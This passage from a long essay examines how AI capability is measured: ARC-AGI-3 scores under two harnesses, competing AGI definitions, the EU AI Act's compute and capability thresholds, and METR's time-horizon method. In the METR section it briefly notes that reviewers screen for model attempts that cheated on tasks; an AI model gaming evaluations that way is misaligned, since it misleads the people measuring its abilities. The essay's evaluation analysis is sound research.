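with a cap slightly above 100%, so that one lucky shortcut cannot distort the total. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and a model that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the model doesn't finish scores zero. In a five-level game, a model that completes only the first three levels can score at most 40%, however efficiently it plays them.

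A total of 50% could therefore mean that a model played half of the games perfectly, or that it finished all of them using about 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the foundation's gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

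When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

### One model, two scores

The foundation tested Astra on 55 games that it does not publish, at six settings of reasoning effort and with two different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives all twelve results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
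|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface. A model can carry forward notes it writes to itself, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long (a step called compaction).

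With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The adapter also made the test cheaper, with the 99.9% run costing about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter score was 34 points above the best standard score. This is slightly puzzling, because at that setting there should be little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve. Compaction may account for much of the gain.

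The 99.9% is the best of the six adapter runs. The foundation runs each configuration only once, so a difference of a point or two between settings could be chance. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats the change from 98.6% in OpenAI's draft announcement to 99.9% in the published one as a discrepancy. But both figures are in the foundation's table, and OpenAI says it reports the highest score at any effort level, so it probably just replaced one run's score with a higher one.

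### Does the harness count?

OpenAI argued for counting it before Astra came out. It had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play these games, and it traced much of the poor performance to the harness. Keeping the model's reasoning and compacting its history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and uses them in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, so it argues that a test without them measures something customers never encounter.

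The comparison with people supports OpenAI here. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, and letting the model remember too would fit Firestone's advice to equalise the obstacles when comparing people with machines. The adapter also contains no hints about the games. According to the website Noqta, Chollet himself would prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings available to every user of a company's interface. Live Science objects that rival developers have no access to the adapter. It does work only with OpenAI's models, but The Next Web points out that any developer who uses those models can turn on the same features.

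The case against starts with the foundation's original policy of publishing official scores without any harness designed for the task. The foundation argued that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". As evidence, it cited a harness that researchers had built while looking at a few of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This is good evidence against harnesses that contain a strategy for particular games, but it has little bearing on a harness that only supplies memory.

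A better objection is that OpenAI's results table compares scores from different setups. It lists Astra's 99.9%, obtained with the adapter, beside Sol's 7.8%, obtained with the standard harness. The Next Web printed the same comparison in its launch coverage but now considers 62.7% against 7.8% the fair one. That is still a very large improvement in one generation.

Another result makes the 99.9% hard to use as a sign of AGI. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, report that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness and about 30% without it. Opus 5 was already available when Astra came out, so if a near-perfect score in a good harness were enough for AGI, Astra would not have been the first model capable of one.

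The two scores therefore suit different claims. The adapter score is the better guide to what OpenAI's product can do in an unfamiliar game. Harding and Sharadin's definition also supports using it, since success under some set of conditions is enough for a capability, even if the model scores lower without the adapter. Comparing different companies' models requires the standard score. The foundation's current testing policy is based on much the same distinction, and the foundation now publishes both scores. Only the standard score still separates the best models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

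### What the benchmark's makers conclude

The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop said there was a lack of evidence that it is. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games test only a small part of that ability. Unlike starting a business or a research project, the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

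The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not moved the goalposts, even though it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. Its reasoning is also sound. A system that cannot learn simple games lacks something that people have, so failing the test can rule out AGI, but a system that passes may still fall short of AGI in other ways.

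It is also hard to use the test to rule out AGI. The foundation expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra did not fully do so. Yet its score of 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The comparison is rough because that estimate is for the public games. In its paper, the foundation described these as easier than the unpublished games, but in its current policy it describes them as harder. Astra may therefore have fallen short of the foundation's standard while playing better than most people would.

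The foundation also suspects that companies have trained models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number codes for the puzzles' colours without being given them. The foundation has not suggested that Astra was trained this way, and it keeps the 55 test games private, but outsiders cannot check OpenAI's training data.

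### Three ways to settle it

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares this definition with OpenAI's test results. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business processes. OpenAI gives no human scores for these tests, so the results can't show whether Astra outperforms people on them.

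OpenAI altered five of the figures in its announcement after publishing it, according to a Fortune investigation that The Next Web summarises. Astra's stated hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, called this "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain such changes. Astra also did badly on GDPval-AA, an independent test that is closer to the charter's wording and uses work tasks from 44 occupations. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra well below GPT-5.6 Sol.

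The charter also does not limit "work" to work at a computer. Astra almost certainly falls short if nursing, farming and construction count, and nobody has yet shown that it meets the definition even for computer work alone.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and several kinds of memory. In 2025 they scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The component scores are more informative than the totals because they show that GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but no points for storing new information in long-term memory.

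Nobody appears to have published a score for Astra on this scale. It would presumably gain points for reasoning. Memory is harder to judge, and raises the harness question again. Hendrycks and his colleagues regard very long inputs as a way of compensating for a missing long-term memory. They might well say the same of compaction, which helps a model keep track of one long task but doesn't teach it anything permanent. They also deduct points for inventing facts. Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test was 51%, well below Sol's 92% but still poor. Astra therefore seems unlikely to score 100%.

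The third possibility was to let a panel decide. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI once contained a clause that would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, and in October 2025 the companies agreed that independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped the clause in April 2026, and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position who welcomed an end to "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". Microsoft now has a licence until 2032 regardless of how far the technology advances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

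Brockman's statement in September therefore had no contractual effect, and no panel had to examine it. A panel would still have had to interpret the charter's wording, since the clause defined AGI in nearly the same way. But panel review was the only one of these arrangements in which someone other than the developer would have given a binding answer.

The definitions can also conflict in principle. A later model that did most jobs better than people by keeping careful files, but never permanently learned anything, would meet the charter's definition and score no more than 90% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. A model that exactly matched a well-educated adult in all ten areas would score 100%, yet it might be no better at accountancy or surgery than a person without professional training, and so fail the charter's definition. The Levels of AGI ladder is less demanding than either,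 because "Competent AGI" has to match only the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which Astra might conceivably do.

### Whether uneven ability rules out any threshold

Some critics think a better definition would not help, because the abilities of current models are too uneven for any single threshold. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, calls this "jagged AGI", according to Entrepreneur. Astra, for example, helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 186 apart, when the best previous bound was 240. But it fails more than half of the business processes in AutomationBench, and Artificial Analysis found it worse than its predecessor at banking support and scientific programming in Python.

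Suppose two models take tests of ten abilities, with 100 as the human level. The first scores 60 on every test. The second scores 100 on six tests and 0 on the other four. Both average 60, so a threshold based on the average cannot distinguish them. Only the second model meets a threshold that requires the human level on most abilities, and only the first meets one that requires at least 50 on every ability.

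A threshold can still be set when ability is uneven, but whoever sets it has to say how strengths and weaknesses combine. Human qualifications already have such rules. For example, a pilot who cannot land does not qualify, however good their navigation is. Hendrycks and colleagues use an average, but a model can reach their 100% only if it has no gaps. The charter says "most", so a model could fail at some jobs and still qualify. A gap within a job may still matter a great deal, because an assistant who prepares perfect invoices but sends them to the wrong customers isn't working autonomously. Unevenness remains a valid objection to Huang's post, and to Brockman's remarks as reported, because neither specifies a rule for combining strengths and weaknesses.

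Astra's abilities are uneven, so crossing a threshold in one area is weaker evidence of its other abilities than it would be for a person. An employer can reasonably assume that someone who solves hard mathematics problems can also follow a filing procedure, but the same assumption about Astra would often be wrong.

In its paper, the ARC Prize Foundation considers "jagged" an imprecise description and argues that models are strong where they have plenty of knowledge and where a computer can check the answers during training. If so, a model's weaknesses are at least partly predictable, and a customer could guess that Astra would do better at proofs than at banking support. Astra's success in unfamiliar games suggests that this explanation is incomplete, unless OpenAI trained the model on similar games.

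Narrow thresholds largely avoid the problem. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra's cybersecurity skills doesn't depend on how well the model handles banking queries, because attacking a computer network doesn't require that ability.

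## The European Union's attempt to define "high-impact capabilities" in law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a capability threshold in law, and a public authority, not the developer, makes the final decision on whether a model has crossed it. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties under the Act. They must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

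### The definition and the presumption

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (Recital 111). Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to such things as public health and fundamental rights.

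This definition compares models with other models, whereas the Levels of AGI ladder compares them with people and developers' risk tiers refer to particular harms. The threshold therefore rises as other models improve, so a model could qualify one year and not the next without losing any capabilities. The definition also doesn't say how many models count as "the most advanced".

Under Article 51, as published on the European Commission's website, a model enters the category if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article names no benchmark, but it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Recital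 111 calls this an "initial threshold", which the EU should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a piece of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold of 10²⁵.

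### What training compute measures

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders such as cloud providers could in principle check it without seeing the model. Using more compute also costs more, so duties based on it fall mainly on companies with large budgets.

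A more detailed study for the Commission, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* and co-written by Lennart Heim (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), shows that training compute is only loosely linked to capability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. But compute correlates only weakly with average performance over many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any one task. In one experiment, further training on well-chosen data raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. A dangerous skill might likewise appear in a model far below the threshold. Some newer models also gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer, which uses compute after training ends.

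Even counting a model's training compute requires judgement. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and learning from it took about 10¹¹, so including the self-play makes the total more than 500 times larger. Erben and colleagues would include it, because the games depended on the state of the model at the time, but they would exclude the compute used to make a dataset that other developers could reuse. Estimates also vary with the method. The two standard methods, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's size and data, differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a model could be below the 10²⁵ threshold by one method, at 0.9 × 10²⁵, and above it by the other, at 1.26 × 10²⁵.

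Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also note that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, which is a reason to lower it. The choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models or mark a fixed level of capability. The Act's definition favours tracking the most advanced models, although an older model remains just as capable of harm after a better one appears.

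### Measuring capability on a scale of difficulty

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the compute study in 2025 as one of six by outside experts. None of the studies represents the Commission's position. Another of the six, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposes classifying models by measured capability. It deals with whether a model is general-purpose, a condition the model must meet before the law considers whether it poses systemic risk.

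Burden and colleagues start with 14 cognitive abilities and keep four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They accept that other choices are defensible. The abilities they leave out include planning, which is important for models that act on their own.

A language model then uses written rubrics to rate how much each test question demands of each ability. The recommended set has more than 16,000 questions. To relate the levels to human performance, the paper proposes calibrating them so that one person in 10ˡ can answer a question at level *l*, or one in 1,000 at level 3. Confirming a level-5 question directly would take around 100,000 people, so the paper suggests testing people on easier questions and extrapolating. As with the Levels of AGI ladder, the result would still depend on which people took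 part.

To find a model's level in a domain, evaluators group the questions by their demand in that domain and discard any that demand more of another ability. The model's level is the point at which it would answer half the questions correctly. If it answers 70% of level-3 questions and 40% of level-4 questions correctly, a straight line between those results crosses 50% at about level 3.7. The 50% mark is a convention from psychological testing. It fits awkwardly with a law about performing tasks "competently", a word that suggests reliability.

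The last step combines the levels from the four domains. An imaginary model with levels of 6, 6, 6 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 4.75. Its geometric mean, which penalises weak areas more, is 3.83, and its harmonic mean, which penalises them most, is 2.67. With a cut-off of 4, the model qualifies only under the arithmetic mean. A regulator could instead require a pass in a set number of domains, such as three of the four.

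### How the cut-off changes the result

Burden and colleagues tried this on 15 models. Ten of them appear below, with the highest of three possible cut-offs that each one passes:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Highest cut-off passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | 4.0 |
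| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 | None |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | None |

Eight of the 15 models qualify as general-purpose at a cut-off of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. The averaging method matters much less. The same models qualify under all three averages at every cut-off the study plots, from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. The results differ only if the cut-off falls in a narrow gap, such as at 4.1, where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model passes on the arithmetic and geometric means but fails on the harmonic. The means are close because these models have fairly even abilities across the four domains, which might not hold if planning were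 one of them. Changing the number of domains a model must pass has a larger effect, and even a small change reclassifies several models.

Burden and colleagues do not prescribe a cut-off, but they say that 4.0 seems to capture the models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But their table puts GPT-4o at 3.90, so it would fail while a 14-billion-parameter model passed. Every Llama model tested would also fail, including the 405B, whose training compute is well above the threshold for systemic risk. A cut-off of 4.0 is hard to reconcile with the Act, because under one of its recitals, models with at least a billion parameters and enough training data should count as general-purpose, which would cover all of these Llama models.

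It is also unclear what 4.0 means in human terms, because nobody has yet calibrated these scores against people. The study describes 3.0 as "intermediate", but on the proposed human scale only one person in 1,000 would answer a level-3 question correctly.

Within each family, larger models reached higher levels, but the gains were smaller at the largest sizes. The study's chart of capability against compute cannot be used to check the legal threshold, because its compute axis stops near 10²² operations even though the largest Llama model on the chart used about 3.8 × 10²⁵, according to Erben and colleagues.

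The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost matches Llama 3.1 405B with less than a fiftieth of the parameters, because its developer trained it on the output of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Counting only the small model's own training compute would miss where its ability came from. The Commission's guidelines partly deal with this by adding the larger model's compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

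### Drawing the line at a reference model

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, address the systemic-risk category itself. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This sum accounted for 69% of the variation:

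$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,M + 3.27\,G + 2.30\,A + 1.98\,H - 5.25$$

$M$ is the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), $G$ on GPQA-diamond (a hard subset of GPQA), $A$ on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, and $H$ on HumanEval (programming). A regulator would choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. This suits the Act's relative definition. The researchers recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

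GPT-4o, used as an illustrative reference, scored 0.993, and nine models reached that score. If the regulator had chosen o1-preview instead, only two would have qualified. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.523, so it would fail the benchmark test even though its training compute is high enough for it to be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

Mistral Large scored 0.942, below the threshold, and would have passed with 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the method robust because adding random errors of about 2.5 percentage points barely changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means an identical order). But that correlation covers all 33 models, most of which are far from the threshold. A company just below it could still be classified differently after a rerun.

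DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33, below several much smaller models, because it kept running out of its token allowance before answering. The researchers acknowledge the fault and present the exercise as a proof of concept. In a real assessment, it would have exempted a leading model from the systemic-risk rules, and the developer would have had little reason to report it. The researchers reply that low scores put off customers, and that a regulator who gets a much better result with the same method should use that result. The regulator could make this check only if it had the staff to rerun the tests.

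### Contesting a classification

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the developer can submit arguments with the notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments not "sufficiently substantiated", the classification stands. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, under the guidelines these arguments should show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and notification may be due before training ends. In that case the developer would have to argue from forecasts, because the model would be unfinished.

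The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data and compute. The developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

The compute threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since or adopted either capability test. An amending law that month postponed other parts of the Act but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global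 turnover or €15 million.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mondaq says the requests concerned safety, security, copyright and training data. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the 60-member scientific panel has also met.

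### A checkable line or a meaningful one

Compute is a poor measure of capability but a reasonable way to decide who must report to a regulator, because two engineers with the same records should get roughly the same figure and a developer can plan around it. The capability tests measure something closer to what the law is about, but their results depend on which domains and reference model are chosen and on whether the test software worked. A company whose model was placed above the threshold could dispute any of these.

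The Act's combination of a compute presumption and a right to contest it seems better than either alone. But wrongly including a weak model is easier to correct than missing a strong one. A developer whose weak model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP has good reason to object, while a developer whose strong model falls below that has little reason to volunteer it, so someone else has to notice. This favours a low threshold with a right to contest. Erben and colleagues' best argument for a higher threshold is that regulators can thoroughly assess only a limited number of models.

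*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using a compute threshold "for now" and proposes a capability-based approach as an option. If that option were open only to developers, they would probably use it to remove strong-looking models from the category and never to add small, capable ones. A capability test would be most useful if the AI Office itself ran it on models below the compute threshold.

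## METR's time horizons: what "can do a day's work" means

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is how many hours a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is easier to picture than the measure Burden and colleagues propose for the EU, which rates a question by how few people can answer it. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best known in AI.

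Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives several reasons not to conclude from a figure like this that a model can do a day's work. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and would be slower than an employee who knows it well.

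### From timed tasks to a curve

METR begins with a set of tasks of very different lengths. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives examples. The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. Writing code for a graphics processor to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies takes about eight hours. One of the hardest tasks, fixing the software that steers a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, takes about 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.

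METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. If nobody succeeds at a task, a researcher estimates its length.

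Each model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, inside a harness that METR chooses after some trial runs. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

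Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. The slope $b$ sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. METR fits $h$ and $b$ to the model's results, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks at its horizon may pass half of its attempts at each task, or it may always pass half of the tasks and always fail the rest. METR finds a mixture. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A customer could rely on GPT-5 for the tasks it always passes, but would have to find out which tasks those are.

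### A worked example

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for Claude Opus 4.6 is 1 hour and 10 minutes. The two horizons determine the slope. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so $b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$ must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The 50% horizon of 719 minutes is 10.3 times the 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and it takes 3.36 doublings to get from one to the other. So $b$ is 1.386 / 3.36, or about 0.41, which means that each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by about a third. The fitted curve then gives these predictions:

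| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 11 hours 59 minutes | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

Saying that the model "can do a day's work" therefore means that it would fail 44% of the time on eight-hour tasks. Whether that is useful depends mainly on how easily someone can check the result.

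An employer who needs 99% reliability might want the 99% horizon. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.595. Dividing that by the slope puts the 99% horizon about 11.1 doublings below the 50% horizon, at about 19 seconds.

The 19-second figure is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The extrapolation is also fragile. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve too shallow. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. The calculation above then gives a 99% horizon of roughly four minutes, about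 13 times the original figure. The curve is therefore good evidence that reliability falls as tasks get longer, but poor evidence of the task length at which a model becomes almost perfectly reliable.

### When a model outgrows the tasks

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its results. The model's estimated time horizon is at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR published this result with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks.

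The uncertainty comes from the shortage of tasks the model cannot do. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks shorter than the horizon and some longer, but its January set has none longer than about 30 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. METR measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest.

METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks at random, with some repeated and others left out, and refitting the curve each time. If a sample omits the few long tasks that a strong model failed, almost nothing limits the estimated horizon, and it rises sharply. The upper end of the interval is 1.7 times the estimate for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, 2.3 times for Claude Opus 4.5, and 5.5 times for Opus 4.6, whose interval Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed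 the Opus 4.6 estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20. METR lowered its estimates for recent models in March after finding a mistake in its curve fitting.

The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the analysis itself. METR tried several alternatives on Opus 4.6 (the 51-minute figure follows from the group's other results):

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
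|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

METR adjusts its time horizons for errors in task lengths. About 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks therefore rank among the longest only because the person who attempted them was unusually slow or the estimate was too high, and a model that passes one gets credit for a longer task than it completed. To correct for this, METR added more random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated the trend back to zero error. It considers the result very uncertain.

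Suppose a safety framework set a threshold at "can do a day's work", defined as a 50% horizon of eight hours. Opus 4.6's estimate is well above that, but its interval includes eight hours, so METR's results wouldn't settle whether it had crossed the threshold. Mythos Preview would just pass, since its interval starts at 8.5 hours, but a modest error in the lengths of the longest tasks would reverse that. If the framework required 80% reliability, Opus 4.6 would fall far short. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's chart as about four hours, so it would fall short too.

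Adding longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, as Lee points out, and few experienced programmers can take a month off from their jobs to do it.

### The November 2026 update

METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evidence on how well public models do at work relevant to AI research, and describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR found some abilities are still growing exponentially and estimated that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original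 set.

The measured growth rate of time horizons depends on the tasks as well as the models. In March 2025 METR reported a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. When it expanded its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models were the same. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

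*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses an unrelated set of machine-learning tasks, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, not far from METR's, but very different time horizons for individual models. It puts Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and GPT-4 at about 24 minutes, roughly seven times METR's. It used a language model to predict how long people would take on the tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

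ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion by reanalysing how METR uses its human times. METR treats the length of each task as exact, whereas ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of people per task, failed attempts, and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, because an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So the evidence that horizons double every few months is firmer than the evidence that a particular model has passed eight hours, which is the kind of claim a capability threshold needs.

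The November update also tested judgement, where the models did worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of them useful. But the same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, when models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Perhaps the bar was a minimum standard some way short of being useful, which would explain how both reports could be true. In another test, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

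The gap probably comes from how models are trained. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and works best when a computer can check them. A computer cannot check whether a new research direction is worth pursuing, and people may not know for months. This also makes performance hard to measure, since METR needs its own staff to judge each design. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

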